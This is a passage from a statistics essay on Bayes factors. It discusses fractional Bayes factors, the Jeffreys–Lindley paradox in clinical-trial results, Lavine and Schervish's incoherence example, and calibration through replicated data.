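O'Hagan (1995), in *Fractional Bayes Factors for Model Comparison*, offered a default for investigators with little prior information. A completely flat prior on the mean does not work, because its height is an arbitrary constant that multiplies B. (The flat prior in the t-test is harmless because both hypotheses share it and the constant cancels.) The method first raises the likelihood to a small power b, which acts like a fraction b of the data, and uses it to turn the flat prior into a proper distribution. The rest of the likelihood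 then compares the hypotheses. For a normal mean the result is

√b · exp((1 − b)z²/2).

This is the earlier formula with 1/(1 + nτ²) replaced by b, so choosing a fraction amounts to choosing τ. For z = 2 and n = 50, a fraction of 1/50 gives a Bayes factor of 1.00 and a fraction of 1/10 gives 1.91.

With b = 1/n, the formula needs only a p-value and a sample size. *Generalized Jeffreys's Approximate Objective Bayes Factor* (Velidi, Kalaria and colleagues, 2025) extends it to tests of several parameters at once and applies it to 71,126 results from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Of the 30,790 results significant at the 5 per cent level, 4,088 had a Bayes factor favouring H0, 487 of them by more than 3 to 1. These 487 are cases of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, and most come from the larger trials.

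If the tests have their stated size, at most about half of the 4,088 results can be type I errors. Velidi and colleagues suggest that these results are type I errors because their share of all results is close to the significance level. But a true H0 gives a non-significant result 95 per cent of the time, and only 40,336 results were non-significant, so at most about 42,500 of the null hypotheses were true. These would produce about 2,100 false rejections. The rest of the 4,088 are probably small real effects that a prior one standard deviation wide penalises heavily.

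Some default priors narrow as the sample grows. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs priors that express complete indifference to the sample size, and the paradox disappears because B no longer depends on n. In the formula used here, one way to do this is to make τ proportional to 1/√n. The drawback, which Johnson's tests share, is that the hypothesis changes whenever someone collects more data.

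The Bayesian Spectacles blog post *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II* argues that sensitivity to the prior is a virtue, because it keeps the factor the same whether one analyses the data all at once, in batches or one at a time. Most of the sensitivity comes from the early forecasts. In Lovric's example, the factor for τ = 0.8 is 1.78 times the factor for τ = 1.5. If the first ten measurements have the same mean as all fifty, the ratio is already 1.72 after those ten. Discarding the early forecasts would remove most of the disagreement between priors, but the factor could then depend on how the data are divided into batches. The argument explains why the factor is sensitive to the prior but doesn't help in choosing τ.

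### Support for a part and for the whole

Averaging causes another difficulty even when everyone accepts the prior. Lavine and Schervish (1999), in *Bayes Factors: What They Are and What They Are Not*, showed that Bayes factors share a logical flaw that Schervish had earlier found in p-values. If one hypothesis implies another, a measure of support should not favour the first while counting against the second. The Bayes factor can do this, as an example with a parameter θ that can be 1, 2 or 3 shows.

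| θ | Prior probability | Likelihood | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.588 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.6 | 0.353 |

The Bayes factor for "θ is 1" against "θ is 2 or 3" is 1/0.35 = 2.86. The Bayes factor for "θ is 1 or 2" against "θ is 3" is 0.55/0.6 = 0.92. So the data favour the claim that θ is 1 but disfavour the claim that θ is 1 or 2, even though the first claim implies the second.

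The posterior probabilities do not conflict in this way. "θ is 1 or 2" has probability 0.647, more than the 0.588 for "θ is 1" alone. But it started at 0.667 and fell slightly, while "θ is 1" started at 0.333 and rose. The Bayes factor depends on these changes. The marginal likelihood of "θ is 1 or 2" is an average over one value that fits very well and one that fits very badly, and it is lower than the likelihood of θ = 3. If the prior had given θ = 2 only a tenth of the weight within that pair, the factor would have been 0.91/0.6 = 1.52, above 1 instead of below it.

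Lovric's reversal works the same way. With z = 2, the data favour the best-fitting mean over 0 by a factor of 7.4. The hypothesis that the mean comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.5 includes that value but averages over many others that fit poorly, so its factor over 0 is 0.68, which favours 0.

Al-Labadi and colleagues deny that this is a flaw. They argue that evidence concerns changes in belief, and that there is no reason for a change to be larger for a wider claim. In their example, a person picked at random from a country's population favours vaccination against COVID-19. Learning this may raise the probability that the person is a graduate over 20 but lower the probability that the person is over 20, if older people without degrees are mostly opposed. They prove that the relative belief ratio is higher for a part than for the whole exactly when it is higher for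 that part than for the remainder.

Their defence is sound, but it restricts what one may say about a Bayes factor. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) reports that Lavine and Schervish themselves concluded that the factor measures the change in a hypothesis's odds, not its current support. Judging that support requires the posterior odds, which *Is the p-value a good measure of evidence?* (2011) lists as coherent, and therefore a prior probability for each hypothesis. Under a rule such as "accept any hypothesis with a factor above 1", someone would accept that θ is 1 but reject that θ is 1 or 2.

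Chugg and colleagues note that the generalised likelihood ratio avoids the conflict. It is 1/0.6 = 1.67 for both comparisons, because adding a badly fitting parameter value to a hypothesis cannot lower its maximum likelihood. For the same reason, it never penalises a hypothesis for being vague.

### Calibrating the factor with replicated data

Egidi and Ntzoufras accept that the Bayes factor depends on the prior and ask how surprising its observed value would be under each hypothesis. They generate many data sets from a hypothesis, compute the Bayes factor for each, and call the resulting distribution a stochastic Bayes factor.

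García-Donato and Chen had proposed a version of this in 2005, drawing the parameters of the replicated data from the prior and choosing the hypothesis under which the observed factor is less surprising. Surprise can be measured by the probability of a factor at least as favorable to the other hypothesis. For Lovric's sample, with z = 2 and n = 50, this probability is 0.046 under H0 for every τ. Under H1 it is 0.27 if τ = 0.8 and 0.15 if τ = 1.5. Both analysts would now choose H1, even though their Bayes factors favor different hypotheses. However, 0.046 is the p-value, and the prior can still reverse the choice, because H0 becomes the less surprising hypothesis when τ is above about 5.

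Egidi and Ntzoufras prefer to draw the parameters from the posterior, as Robert had suggested in 2014. The replicated data under H1 then resemble the observed data, and the prior's width has little effect. The probability under H1 becomes 0.51 for τ = 0.8 and 0.50 for τ = 1.5. But this method fits H1 to the data before testing it on the same data, while a simple H0 has no parameters to fit. Robert considered this double use of the data harmless as long as nobody based a decision on the result. His defence does not apply to Egidi and Ntzoufras, who use the distributions to choose between models. Their procedure is partly protected because it declares a model dominant only if the observed factor and both sets of replicated factors clearly support it.

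They also prove, under certain conditions, that the average replicated factor points to the true model in large samples if the parameters are drawn from the posterior, but not always if they are drawn from the prior. The result cannot extend to a simple H0, which has no parameters to draw. Replicated data from H0 are then the same under either method, and the factor for H1 averages exactly 1 at every sample size, as any likelihood ratio does when H0 is true.

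The replicated Bayes factors are more useful for showing how much the observed one could have varied. With τ = 0.8, about seven in ten samples replicated under H1 give a factor between 0.2 and 39. The two analysts' factors, 1.21 and 0.68, differ little compared with that range.
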